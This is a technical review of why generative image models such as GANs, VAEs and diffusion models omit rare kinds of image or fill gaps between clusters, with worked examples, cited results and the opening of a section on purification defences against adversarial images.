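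GANs are still faster than standard diffusion models because they generate an image in one pass through the network, while diffusion models need many. Newer methods are narrowing this gap. Pixel Mean Flows, cited earlier for its experiments on dimension, also generates an image in one pass.

GANs are now less common as complete image generators, but discriminators are still used, notably in the autoencoders behind latent diffusion models. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025), a survey, describes an earlier example, VQ-GAN, which uses a discriminator while learning a collection of visual parts and then a transformer to arrange the parts into a picture.

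The survey also covers GANs for enlarging photographs, filling in missing areas, and turning sketches into faces or satellite pictures into maps. Some of these tasks start from an existing image, which narrows down what the generator has to produce. GANs also remain useful for finding an image with a particular property. Neuroscientists have searched GANs' latent spaces for pictures that strongly activate a chosen brain cell, which is far easier than searching pixel by pixel because they only have to adjust a few hundred numbers.

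Factories and hospitals want to use GANs to create examples of rare faults and diseases. De Mitri and colleagues warn that GANs deteriorate quickly when training data are scarce, and may then copy their training examples or produce too little variety.

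## Why rare images go missing from the learned distribution

A model can produce convincing pictures and still omit whole kinds of image, as the face generator that produced no hats did. Rare kinds are the most likely to go missing, because they are absent from the training data, because the training objective barely penalises the model for omitting them, or because the discriminator is too small to detect the omission.

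### Kinds of image that the data miss

If a kind of image makes up a fraction $p$ of all photographs, then $N$ randomly chosen training images include none of that kind with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is about $e^{-pN}$. If 1 in 100,000 photographs is of that kind and the training set has 50,000 images, as CIFAR-10's does, this probability is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. The chance of exactly one example is 30%, and the chance of two or more is 9%. A training set would need about 300,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

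Rare kinds of image can together make up a substantial share of photographs. Suppose 10,000 kinds each have a frequency of 1 in 100,000, so that together they make up a tenth of all photographs. A training set of 50,000 images would include about 5,000 pictures of these kinds, but about 6,100 of the 10,000 kinds would not appear in it. Roughly one new photograph in 16 would belong to a kind missing from training.

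By recombining features from other images, a model can sometimes produce a kind of image that its training data lacked, such as a yellow lorry after training on yellow cars and red lorries. But the data don't show how common yellow lorries are. A single example helps only a little, because one photograph of a pangolin shows one pose in one light and almost nothing about how pictures of pangolins vary.

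### Two directions of KL divergence

When a rare kind is in the training data, the objective determines how much the model loses by omitting it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

KL($p$‖$q$) is an average over images drawn from $p$, so swapping the two distributions changes the result. KL(data‖model) averages over real images and becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a kind of image that occurs in the data. KL(model‖data) averages over generated images, so it leaves out any kind of image that the model never generates.

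Suppose 1% of real photographs show ostriches. One model never generates an ostrich but is otherwise correct. Another generates every kind of photograph in the right proportions, except that 1% of its images are too garbled to be real photographs.

| Model | KL(data‖model) | KL(model‖data) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ostriches | infinite | 0.010 | 0.0035 |
| 1% garbled pictures | 0.010 | infinite | 0.0035 |

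Maximising likelihood is the same as minimising KL(data‖model), so it rules out the first model but tolerates the second. The original GAN objective, which corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, treats the two faults equally. Most GANs use the non-saturating loss instead. With the best possible discriminator, Arjovsky and Bottou proved, each generator update under this loss follows the slope of

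$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data}).$$

For the model without ostriches, this is 0.010 − 0.007, or about 0.003. Learning to draw ostriches would therefore improve the generator's objective very little, while drawing them badly could worsen that objective a great deal.

The generator's training signal has the same bias, because the discriminator's gradient reaches the generator only through generated images. Even if the discriminator has learned that pictures of ostriches are always real, this does not affect the generator's update when no generated image resembles an ostrich.

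*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (Li and Malik, 2018) contrasts GANs, which can omit training images, with models trained by maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a training set is the product of the densities of its images, so a single density near zero pulls the whole product toward zero. Li and Malik conclude that likelihood training guarantees full recall, meaning that the model covers all the variety in the data. Sharper samples from models trained this way were therefore a sign of a better model, whereas a GAN's samples can also become sharper because it no longer produces the difficult images.

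Maximizing likelihood does not guarantee full recall. It penalizes a model only for missing images in the training set, and, as in the VAE example, the penalty for nearly omitting a kind of image is small. If ostriches appear in one of every hundred real images but a model generates them only once in a million, KL(data‖model) rises by only about 0.08 nats.

The formula for GANs assumes access to the true distribution of photographs. Li and Malik point out that a training set is a finite list, so KL(model‖data) measured against it is infinite for any model that produces a new image. The formula is therefore a better guide to which errors a GAN tends to make than to how many it makes.

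### Discriminators of limited size

Real discriminators are also far from the best possible ones. A theorem in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) implies that a generator with very little variety can come close to the optimum of the GAN objective. Against a discriminator with $p$ adjustable weights, a generator that produces only $p/\varepsilon^2$ different images, up to a logarithmic factor, can come within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum.

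The proof considers a generator that produces only $m$ images, a random sample of the real ones. For any one discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1, the average output over the sample differs from the average over all real images by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The logarithm of the number of noticeably different discriminators with $p$ weights is roughly proportional to $p$. Once $m$ is somewhat larger than $p/\varepsilon^2$, the two averages therefore almost certainly differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every such discriminator at once.

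With a million weights and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 100 million images, before the logarithmic factor. This is more than most training sets contain, but a tiny fraction of all possible photographs. Giving the discriminator more training images does not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size. The generator does not have to memorise anything either, since its $m$ images can all differ from the training images.

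*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) gives conditions under which even limited discriminators can distinguish any two different distributions, and argues that several practical GANs satisfy them. Such a discriminator may detect some difference between a varied distribution and a repetitive one, but the difference can be so small that training does little to remove it.

Arora and colleagues proved that such repetitive generators exist, but did not establish whether training produces them. They also proposed training several generators and discriminators together. On CIFAR-10, training five of each raised a standard quality score from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN five times as large reached 7.34.

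### The birthday test

In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) looked for this problem in trained GANs by counting duplicates to estimate how many different images each GAN produces. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, if a generator produces $N$ images equally often, a batch of $s$ contains no duplicates with probability about $e^{-s^2/2N}$. Duplicates become more likely than not when $s$ is a little above $\sqrt{N}$, so $s^2$ at that point is a rough upper estimate of $N$.

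Exact duplicates almost never occur because a generator's output is continuous. Arora and Zhang therefore used a computer to find the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then judged by eye whether any pair showed the same picture. A better similarity measure could only find more duplicates, which would lower the estimate of how many distinct images the generator can produce.

Batches of about 400 faces generated by a DCGAN trained on CelebA contained a duplicate at least half the time. This implies at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in the training set. The duplicated faces differed from their nearest training images, so the GAN was not simply copying. A mixture of three DCGANs, trained by the method of Arora and colleagues, did no better than one. For a GAN trained together with an encoder, batches had to reach about 1,000 faces to contain duplicates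 as often. This implies about a million distinct faces, five times the size of the training set but still few compared with the variety of faces in every pose and light.

They also tested a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, one class at a time. Duplicates appeared once a batch held about 500 images for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but only 50 for cars and frogs. Squaring the batch size gives an estimate of 2,500 different car pictures that the GAN can produce, although the dataset has 6,000.

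To test whether diversity depends on discriminator size, Arora and Zhang trained eight DCGANs whose discriminators had between 16 and 128 channels in their first layer. The estimated number of distinct images grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This fits the theorem, although they describe the experiment as a crude first test.

A single overproduced image can make the birthday test underestimate how varied a model's output is. If one picture makes up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 will probably contain it at least twice, however varied the other 90% may be. Something similar happened with a GAN trained on bedrooms, where 43 of 900 samples had the same noise pattern. The test also failed on VAEs, because the faces they generated were too blurred to tell whether two were the same. At best, the test estimates how many images carry most of the probability,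 and it cannot show which kinds are missing.

### Missing people, cars and fences

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) identified which kinds of object are missing from generated pictures. They used a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 classes, such as person, door or curtain, and compared the area each class covered in 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real ones. People, cars and fences covered much less area in pictures from a progressive GAN trained on churches than in real church pictures. Two samples of real bedroom pictures differed only slightly when compared in the same way, so the method is accurate enough to detect such gaps.

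A low count could mean that the GAN draws people too badly for the labelling network to recognise them. To find out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing people or fences and searched for the closest pictures the generator could produce. Searching the latent space of a deep generator often fails, so they searched the possible inputs to its later layers. These layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and more, so if they cannot reproduce an object, the whole generator cannot either.

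Searching for the generator input that best reproduces an image worked almost perfectly on the GAN's own pictures, so the search is unlikely to be the reason for the failures on real photographs. In those failures, the reconstruction kept the church but replaced the person in front of it with plausible background. A defence against adversarial attacks would also erase the person if it replaced each photograph with the generator's closest match.

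A single number summarises the same comparison for bedrooms, using the means and covariances of the areas that objects cover. It was 428.4 for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, 85.2 for a progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, where lower is better. StyleGAN still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

GANs can drop a kind of image because it is hard to generate, even if the training data contain plenty of examples. People and cars, for instance, are common in photographs of churches, but they are difficult to draw and usually take up a small part of the picture. A generator that draws them risks a visible flaw, while one that leaves them out still produces a believable church. One would expect such omissions from an objective that penalises unrealistic pictures much more than missing content.

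### Recall and coverage

Bau and colleagues' method works only for objects that the labelling network recognises. More general measures compare real and generated images in the feature space of a pretrained network, where similar pictures lie close together. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside a ball around at least one generated image, where each ball reaches that image's *k*-th nearest generated neighbour. Coverage uses balls around the real images instead, each reaching the *k*-th nearest real neighbour, and is the share of these balls that contain a generated image.

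Each measure can miss an omission that the other detects. Suppose a single number describes each image, and *k* is 1. Four common real images lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a rare one lies at 10. The generated images lie at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the rare kind is missing.

- Recall is 80%, which is correct. The balls around the generated images have radius 1, so none of them reaches 10.
- Coverage is 100%, which is wrong. The rare image's nearest real neighbour is 7 away, so its ball stretches from 3 to 17 and contains the generated image at 3.5.

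If the generator also produces a garbled image at 20, that image's nearest generated neighbour is 16.5 away. The ball around it therefore contains the rare image, and recall rises to 100%, although the generator has only become worse. Coverage is less sensitive to such outliers because its balls depend only on real images.

Both measures are averages over a sample of real images. A kind of image that makes up one thousandth of the sample can change either measure by at most 0.001, and a kind absent from the sample cannot change either. Finding out whether a model produces a particular rare kind of image requires testing for it directly.

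### Newer GAN losses

The GANs in these experiments date from 2015 to 2018, and some later ones drop far fewer kinds of image. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode dropping to the way an ordinary discriminator scores each image by itself. If a single threshold separates real from generated images, the generator can reduce its loss by moving all its images just past the threshold, even if they all become the same kind.

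Huang and colleagues' GAN, R3GAN, uses an older loss that depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a generated image and a real one. The loss compares each generated image with many different real images, so there is no single threshold to cross. They cite a proof that this loss has no local minima at which the generator has dropped some kinds of image, whereas the ordinary loss has exponentially many. Because training with the paired loss does not always converge, they add penalties on the discriminator's gradient at both real and generated images.

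Each picture in Stacked MNIST combines three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common kinds of picture. A GAN trained with the ordinary loss produced 693 of these kinds, while one trained with the paired loss and the same penalties produced all 1,000. KL(model‖data), computed from how often each kind appeared, was 0.927 with the ordinary loss and 0.078 with the paired loss. The 307 missing kinds account for only log(1000/693), or 0.37, of the 0.927, so the ordinary GAN must also have produced the other 693 kinds very unevenly.

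The result contradicts the claim that GANs inevitably drop kinds of image, but it is an easy test of rarity. Every kind makes up one in a thousand training pictures, and a kind that made up one in a million would be a harder test. A better loss also cannot supply kinds that are missing from the data. The generator still starts from a connected latent space, which can cause it to drop rare kinds for a separate, geometric reason.

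### Diffusion models and rare classes

Diffusion models have a reputation for avoiding this problem. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, credits them with high diversity and no mode collapse, and calls them promising for that purpose. There is good reason to expect broad coverage, because a diffusion model has to denoise every training image, and ignoring ostriches raises its loss on ostrich images. But the loss is an average, and rare images contribute little to it.

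A diffusion model can also fail on a rare class while still generating it, and a count of how often each class appears would not reveal this. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) examined a standard diffusion model trained on data in which some classes had few examples. The model's pictures of rare classes clustered around individual training images. Among 1,000 generated pictures, the ten closest to a given training image were often near-copies of it, and the model's pictures of tables repeated the same few designs.

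Some researchers have proposed replacing the usual bell-curve noise in diffusion models with noise that has more extreme values, partly to help with rare classes. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) tested this idea on a version of CIFAR-100 thinned out so that the largest class had ten times as many training images as the smallest, and counted how many acceptable images of rare classes each model produced. In this test, two models with such noise recovered rare classes considerably less well than ordinary diffusion models.

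Large models miss rare images too. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, on species that are rare in its training data. For species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, precision was 0.70, but recall was 0.15 and coverage 0.27. Most generated images looked realistic, but few real photographs had a similar generated image. Changing the sampling procedure raised recall only to 0.18 and coverage to 0.30. Differences in photographic style may explain some of the gap.

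Other proposed remedies give rare classes more weight in training or correct for their scarcity during sampling. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews several of these. It also describes AdaGAN, an older method that trains GANs one after another, each time giving more weight to the training images that the earlier GANs missed.

### Guidance and typical images

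A diffusion model may have learned a kind of image and still rarely produce it, because of how people use the model. Most systems rely on classifier-free guidance, which combines two predictions at each step. One, $v(x \mid c)$, uses the prompt or class label $c$, and the other, $v(x)$, ignores it:

$$v_\gamma = \gamma\, v(x \mid c) + (1-\gamma)\, v(x).$$

At a guidance scale of $\gamma = 1$, the model uses only its prediction with the prompt. At $\gamma = 4$, it takes four times that prediction and subtracts three times its prediction without the prompt, which exaggerates whatever the prompt adds. The pictures usually become clearer and less varied.

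*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact effect of guidance in a simplified model, where the images for a prompt form several bell-shaped clusters and the images without a prompt form one. Guidance pushes the clusters further apart and shifts probability towards one typical image, the one the model produces if it starts from zeros instead of random noise. However strong the guidance, the region this shift favours is never narrower than the natural spread of a single cluster.

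A test of the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, used prompts that gave two outcomes about equally often without guidance, such as an animal facing left or right. As guidance increased, the outcome shown in the typical image became more common, but the other did not disappear. A diffusion model's coverage therefore depends on its guidance setting as well as its training. Stronger guidance can make images that are already rare for a prompt even rarer.

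### Covering the manifold before learning the density

A recent theory suggests that diffusion models learn which images are possible before they learn how common each one is. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, define coverage differently from the measure above. A model covers the data at resolution $\delta$ if, for every point $y$ on the manifold,

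$$P_{\text{model}}(B_\delta(y)) \ge c\,P_{\text{data}}(B_\delta(y)),$$

where $B_\delta(y)$ is the set of images within distance $\delta$ of $y$ along the manifold, thickened slightly to include images just off it, and $c$ is a positive constant. No neighbourhood of this size may be missing, but with $c = 0.01$ some could appear at a hundredth of their proper frequency.

Coverage comes first because the score points almost straight towards the manifold when noise is weak. At a distance $h$ from the manifold, with noise of variance $t$, the part of the score that points towards the manifold has size $h/t$. The part that points along it, towards more common images, stays roughly constant as $t$ shrinks. At $t = 0.0001$ and $h = 0.01$, the first part is 100, while the second might be around 1. A network that has learned the score only roughly can therefore get the first part nearly right and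 the second quite wrong.

Such a network still produces a wide spread of images. Strong noise scatters the training images into the space around them, and the last steps of generation pull the scattered points back onto the manifold, where they fill the gaps between training images. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the generated points moved close to the manifold early in training, and the model began copying training examples only later.

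With $N$ training images on a $k$-dimensional manifold, the diffusion model provably covers the data at a resolution of about $N^{-\beta/4k}$, where $\beta$ measures how smooth the manifold is. A model that only repeats its training images cannot do better than about $N^{-1/k}$, so the diffusion model has the finer resolution if $\beta$ is above 4. In high dimensions the gain is modest. For 50,000 images, 26 dimensions and $\beta = 8$, the two resolutions are 0.44 and 0.66, ignoring constants. Even 0.44 is very coarse if the manifold is about one unit across.

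The proof also requires the density to stay above a fixed positive minimum everywhere on the manifold. The theorem's constant $c$ depends on that minimum, so it guarantees little about very rare images. The proof assumes too that the manifold is a single connected piece, whereas Brown and colleagues argue that image datasets consist of several separate pieces.

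## Why continuous generators fill the gaps between kinds of image

If photographs form several separate pieces, no GAN or VAE can reproduce them exactly, however long it trains. Its latent codes form a single connected space, and a continuous function always maps a connected space to a connected set of images. A generator that has learned to produce cats and lorries therefore also produces some images in between.

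### The connectedness theorem

A function is continuous if its output never jumps when its input changes gradually. The networks used as generators and decoders are continuous because they are built from continuous operations, such as addition, multiplication and replacing negative values with zero. Suppose one latent code gives a cat and another gives a lorry. As the code moves along the straight line between them, the image moves through pixel space without jumping. If images of cats and images of lorries form two separate closed sets, the image has to leave one set before it can enter the other, so some codes on the line give images that are neither.

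*Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) proves that a continuous generator that produces images from two separated sets must also produce images outside both, if its latent space is connected and every region of that space has positive probability. Because the generator is continuous and the latent space is connected, the range of outputs is connected too. If every output belonged to one of the two sets, the whole range would lie inside just one of them, and the other would have probability zero.

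Brown and colleagues prove a similar theorem that also rules out the popular fix of drawing codes from a mixture of several bell curves instead of one. A bell curve never reaches zero, so codes between the peaks still occur, only less often.

Neither proof gives the proportion of generated images that fall in the gap, and one in a billion would hardly matter. That proportion depends on how steep the generator is, meaning how fast its output can change as the code changes.

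### How many images fall in the gap

Suppose the data consist of two equally common points, −1 and 1, and the generator's input is a single number *z* drawn from a standard bell curve. Suppose also that the generator's slope is at most 10. If it treats the two points equally, the best it can do is output −1 for *z* below −0.1, rise in a straight line, and output 1 for *z* above 0.1. Outputs between −0.9 and 0.9 then come from values of *z* between −0.09 and 0.09, which make up 7.2% of all inputs. A generator ten times as steep would lower this to 0.7%, but no finite slope would lower it to zero.

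The generator can also reduce the number of bad outputs by moving the rise away from zero, to where values of *z* are less common. This makes one of the clusters rarer. Counting outputs of 0.9 or more as the smaller cluster, and keeping the slope at 10, the lowest possible shares are:

| Outputs in the smaller cluster | Outputs in the gap | Gap outputs per output in the smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
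| 46% | 7.2% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 3.5% | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.59% | 0.59 |
| 0.01% | 0.010% | 1.0 |

Including a rare cluster adds few bad outputs in total, but many relative to the cluster's size. When the cluster makes up one in 10,000 images, the generator produces about one bad output for every good one from the cluster. If the training objective penalises unrealistic images more than missing ones, the generator can score better by dropping the cluster.

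More latent numbers do not help. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that for any set of images $A$,

$$P(A_r) \ge \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{L} + \Phi^{-1}(P(A))\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the generator produces an image in a set, $A_r$ is the set of all images within distance $r$ of $A$, $L$ is the largest slope, and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$. In the example, let $A$ be all outputs up to −0.9 and let $r$ be 1.8. Then $P(A)$ is 0.464 and the right-hand side is 0.536, and the difference is the same 7.2%. The formula contains neither the number of pixels nor the number of latent variables. This is because the cheapest border between two parts of a bell-shaped latent distribution is always flat, so a generator with 512 latent numbers can do no better than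 one with a single number.

This still matters when the clusters overlap slightly. Two equally common bell-shaped clusters overlap, so a continuous generator can match them exactly, but only if it is steep enough. By the bound of Salmona and colleagues, clusters of width 1 require a slope of at least 90 when their centres are 6 apart, and at least about 270,000 when they are 10 apart. *One-Step Generative Flows from Unpaired Data* (2026) shows, in one dimension, that an impossibility result for fully disconnected data extends to nearly disconnected data.

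With more clusters, more of the generator's output falls in the gaps, because the latent space needs more borders. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper limit on precision for a generator that covers many equally common clusters, assuming it divides its latent space equally among them. With clusters 2 units apart and a slope of 10, as in the example, precision is at most 81% for 1,000 clusters and 65% for a million.

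### Bad images or missing clusters

A continuous generator can cover every cluster and produce bad images in between, or drop some clusters to avoid those images. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed this trade-off as an explanation for mode dropping. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on points from four separate line segments. In all five runs, it learned one connected shape that linked the segments and avoided the empty centre, which kept the area of bad output small.

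Khayatkhoei and colleagues also trained a GAN on 20,000 faces and 20,000 bedrooms. It produced faces, bedrooms and pictures that combined the two. Nobody would expect this dataset to contain a smooth series of photographs from a face to a bedroom, so the experiment demonstrates the problem but doesn't establish that ordinary datasets have it. They acknowledge that they assumed disconnected data throughout.

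VAEs and GANs tend to make opposite errors. When Salmona and colleagues trained both on two bell-shaped clusters centred at −10 and 10, the VAE covered both clusters but also filled much of the gap. The GAN left the gap nearly empty but missed parts of the clusters. The GAN's generator had become much steeper than the VAE's decoder. VAE training implicitly limits the decoder's slope.

Many GANs also limit the generator's slope to stabilise training. In the same experiments, a common technique that keeps the slope below 1 made the GAN produce only one of the two clusters. Allowing slopes of about 5, 15 and 25 brought back the second cluster, but made the GAN more likely to collapse onto a few outputs.

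### One autoencoder per class

Brown and colleagues used this weakness of generators to test whether real image datasets are disconnected. If they are, several small models, each trained on one piece, should do better than a single model trained on everything. The test compared one Wasserstein autoencoder trained on the whole dataset with a set of smaller ones, one per class, that together used the same amount of computation and memory. Wasserstein autoencoders, like VAEs, are trained so that their codes follow a known distribution.

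The separate autoencoders have more adjustable weights in total, which alone could give them an advantage. As a control, the researchers divided the images into groups at random. In another version, a clustering algorithm grouped the images without using the labels. The table gives the FID of each version, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Single autoencoder | One per class | Random groups | One per cluster |
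|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 | 11.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 | 35.3 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 | 139.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 | 134.3 |

The results for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 fit the prediction. Dividing the data by class helped, while dividing it at random made the images worse. The SVHN results are inconclusive, because the scores varied widely between runs and the random groups did best.

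On CIFAR-100, one autoencoder per class did far worse than a single one. Brown and colleagues suggest that each class has too few images, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because random groups of about the same size scored 146.5. They also write that giving the class label to a single autoencoder improves its results on this dataset, but their table lists a worse score with the label (206.0) than without it (145.0). The score of 134.3 for clusters is better evidence, and suggests that CIFAR-100 has useful divisions that its 100 labels do not follow.

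The experiment is good evidence that a single latent space suits these datasets badly, and weaker evidence that the datasets consist of separate pieces. Brown and colleagues call disconnected data the simplest explanation for the improvements, but a single autoencoder would have nearly as much trouble with two classes joined by a thin bridge, or with a connected shape that cannot be laid flat, such as a sphere.

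### The path through grey

In the density model of Guth and colleagues, a path connects any two photographs without the density ever falling much below that of the less probable one. The path fades the first photograph to plain grey, adjusts the brightness of the grey, and fades in the second photograph. Lowering contrast raises the density, and changing the brightness of the grey has little effect on it.

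Blending the photographs directly usually fails. When the original pair had medium or high density, the blend's density dropped sharply even if it contained only a little of the second image. Blends of dense textures were an exception. Their density rose slightly, because a blend of two textures is another texture with lower contrast.

If every faded photograph counts as a natural image, the set of natural images is connected, so it does not consist of separate pieces in the strictest sense. Ordinary scenes can also change continuously from one kind to another. A camera that pans from a cat to a lorry records a real photograph at every moment, and thick fog can turn any scene grey.

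A generator's difficulty depends on how much probability lies between two kinds of image, and a path of high density between them can contain almost none. Halving the contrast of a set of 64 × 64 greyscale images shrinks its volume by a factor of 2^4,096, or about 10^1,233. Even if the density of the faded images were 10^1,000 times higher, their total probability would be 10^233 times lower, so a dataset would contain hardly any photographs near the middle of a path that passes through them.

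Brown and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with those of Guth and colleagues. The set of possible photographs can be connected while the photographs in a dataset form clusters with very little between them. The inequality of Salmona and colleagues applies in both cases. A generator with limited slope that followed the path through grey would produce faded photographs instead of half-cats, but still far too many of them.

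A generator may also avoid the grey path because it is longer. If two unrelated images are equally far from plain grey and lie in perpendicular directions from it, going through grey is 41% further than going straight. If the generator's output changes at the same rate along both paths, the longer one takes up more of the latent space. The mixtures of faces and bedrooms suggest that real generators take shorter paths.

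The density along the grey path is also less certain than that of ordinary photographs. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that their training cannot guarantee correct values away from the data, and very faint images may be rare in ImageNet. Salmona and colleagues say it is still an open question whether natural images form well-separated clusters. They point out that GANs do well on the CelebA faces, which may mean that this dataset has no large gaps.

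### Remedies and their costs

Using several generators removes the theorem's main assumption, because their ranges do not have to connect to each other. Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained a set of smaller generators together with a network that predicts which generator made an image. They rewarded the generators for being easy to tell apart, so that each would specialise in a different kind of image.

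Nobody knows how many generators a dataset needs. When five generators were used equally often on the faces and bedrooms, the mixtures disappeared, but the surplus generators produced images that were neither faces nor bedrooms. Khayatkhoei and colleagues solved this by also learning how often to use each generator, so the surplus ones gradually fell out of use. The FID improved from 8.30 for a single generator to 7.67. But a very rare kind of image may still not get its own generator, because the method learns the generators' frequencies from the data.

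Another option is to keep a single generator and discard its worst images. A generator's output has to change quickly as it crosses a gap. Tanielian and colleagues therefore measure how much each image changes when they add a little noise to its code, and reject the images that change most. This requires no retraining. On a simple dataset with nine clusters, keeping the 70% of samples that changed least removed almost all the bad ones.

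On real images the gain was smaller, and the output became somewhat less varied. Discarding a fifth of the images raised precision on Fashion-MNIST from 86.3% to 89.8% but lowered recall from 88.2% to 84.9%. The FID worsened from 259.7 to 396.2, although Tanielian and colleagues consider FID unsuitable for disconnected data. The method also worked on BigGAN. For varied classes such as bubbles, it did better than the usual method of discarding unusual codes, but not for simpler classes such as parachutes.

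Autoencoders can use several latent spaces, called charts after the maps in an atlas. Each chart has its own encoder and decoder and covers one region of the data. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues write that in earlier models of this type, it is hard to choose the right chart for an image, and there is no obvious way to move between images in different charts.

*Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection* (Coomans, Nimier-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with several charts, each with its own encoder and latent space. Every encoder processes each image, and the model assigns the image mainly to the chart that places it closest to the centre of its latent space with the least uncertainty. Without any labels, the charts specialised in kinds of image, such as sandals or shoes with heels. After training, the researchers look for "portals", regions that the model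 assigns equally to two charts. To move between two images, the model follows a chain of charts, crossing from one to the next at a portal.

The table compares ten charts with a single VAE that has the same total number of weights. It gives the FID of newly generated images and of reconstructions.

| Dataset | Generated, VAE | Generated, ten charts | Reconstructed, VAE | Reconstructed, ten charts |
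|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.8 | 13.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.3 | 37.7 | 31.3 | 32.8 |
| CelebA | 30.4 | 27.8 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

The charts generate better images, but they reconstruct existing ones slightly less well because each decoder has only a fraction of the weights. The improvement is smallest on CelebA, as expected if faces form a single cluster. On that dataset, a VAE with one decoder and a mixture of bell curves for its codes scored 28.0, about as good as the charts. Encoding an image takes ten encoders instead of one, and the user has to choose the number of charts. Coomans and colleagues expect that larger datasets will require combining the method with more advanced models.

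Diffusion models avoid much of the problem by applying a network many times. If each of 100 steps stretches distances by a factor of 1.1, the total stretch is a factor of about 14,000. In the experiments of Salmona and colleagues, a diffusion model reproduced two separate clusters without filling the gap between them, although its network was less steep than the GAN's generator. But on images of 3s and 7s, it produced the two digits in the wrong proportions. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) reports that diffusion models and related methods also overestimate the probability of rare events between clusters.

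The newer one-step generators lose this advantage. *Morphological Flow Matching* proves that a one-step generator with a smooth network also cannot match separate clusters exactly.

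## Cleaning manipulated images by mapping them onto the learned manifold

A generator that produces an occasional half-cat is still useful for making pictures, because people can throw the half-cats away. The same flaw is more serious in a defence, where an opponent chooses the input. The training objectives described so far are averages over images from the data or the model, so very improbable images barely affect them. Security depends on the worst case instead. If $\ell(x)$ is 1 when a classifier mislabels an image $x$ and 0 otherwise, the average-case and worst-case error rates are

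$$\mathbb{E}_x[\ell(x)] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The worst-case rate counts an image as an error if any change $\delta$ up to size $\epsilon$ leads to a wrong label. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this rate. Testers cannot try every possible change, so they report the share of images for which they found no change that causes a wrong label. A weak search therefore makes a defence look better than it is.

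Testing a classifier with random changes to an image is a poor guide to its worst case. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) propose that a change of a given size fools a classifier if it points closely enough in one particular direction. If the component along this direction had to be at least a fifth of the change's total length, a random change to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, would meet the condition less than once in 10^28 tries, but an attacker would only have to find the direction once. Liu and Wei tested their idea on 1,000 images by gradually rotating random changes towards one of the same size that misleads the classifier. For most images, the classifier's accuracy dropped abruptly at some point during the rotation, as they had predicted.

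### The idea behind purification

Purification is meant to remove a manipulation before the classifier receives the image. A generative model maps the input onto, or at least towards, the set of images it has learned, and the classifier labels the result. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) explain the reasoning in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. Suppose each class has its own manifold, the manifolds do not touch, and the classifier labels every point on them correctly. Any misclassified image then lies off the manifolds, so moving it to the nearest point on them should correct the label.

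The nearest point on the manifold has the right class whenever the manipulation is smaller than half the distance between classes. For example, if the nearest lorry image is 3 units away from a cat image and an attacker moves the cat image by 1 unit, the result is 1 unit from the original and at least 2 units from any lorry image. Many tests on CIFAR-10 allow each of an image's 3,072 pixel values to change by up to 8/255 of full brightness, which moves the image by at most 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.7. Two photographs whose pixel values typically differ by a quarter of full brightness are about 14 apart.

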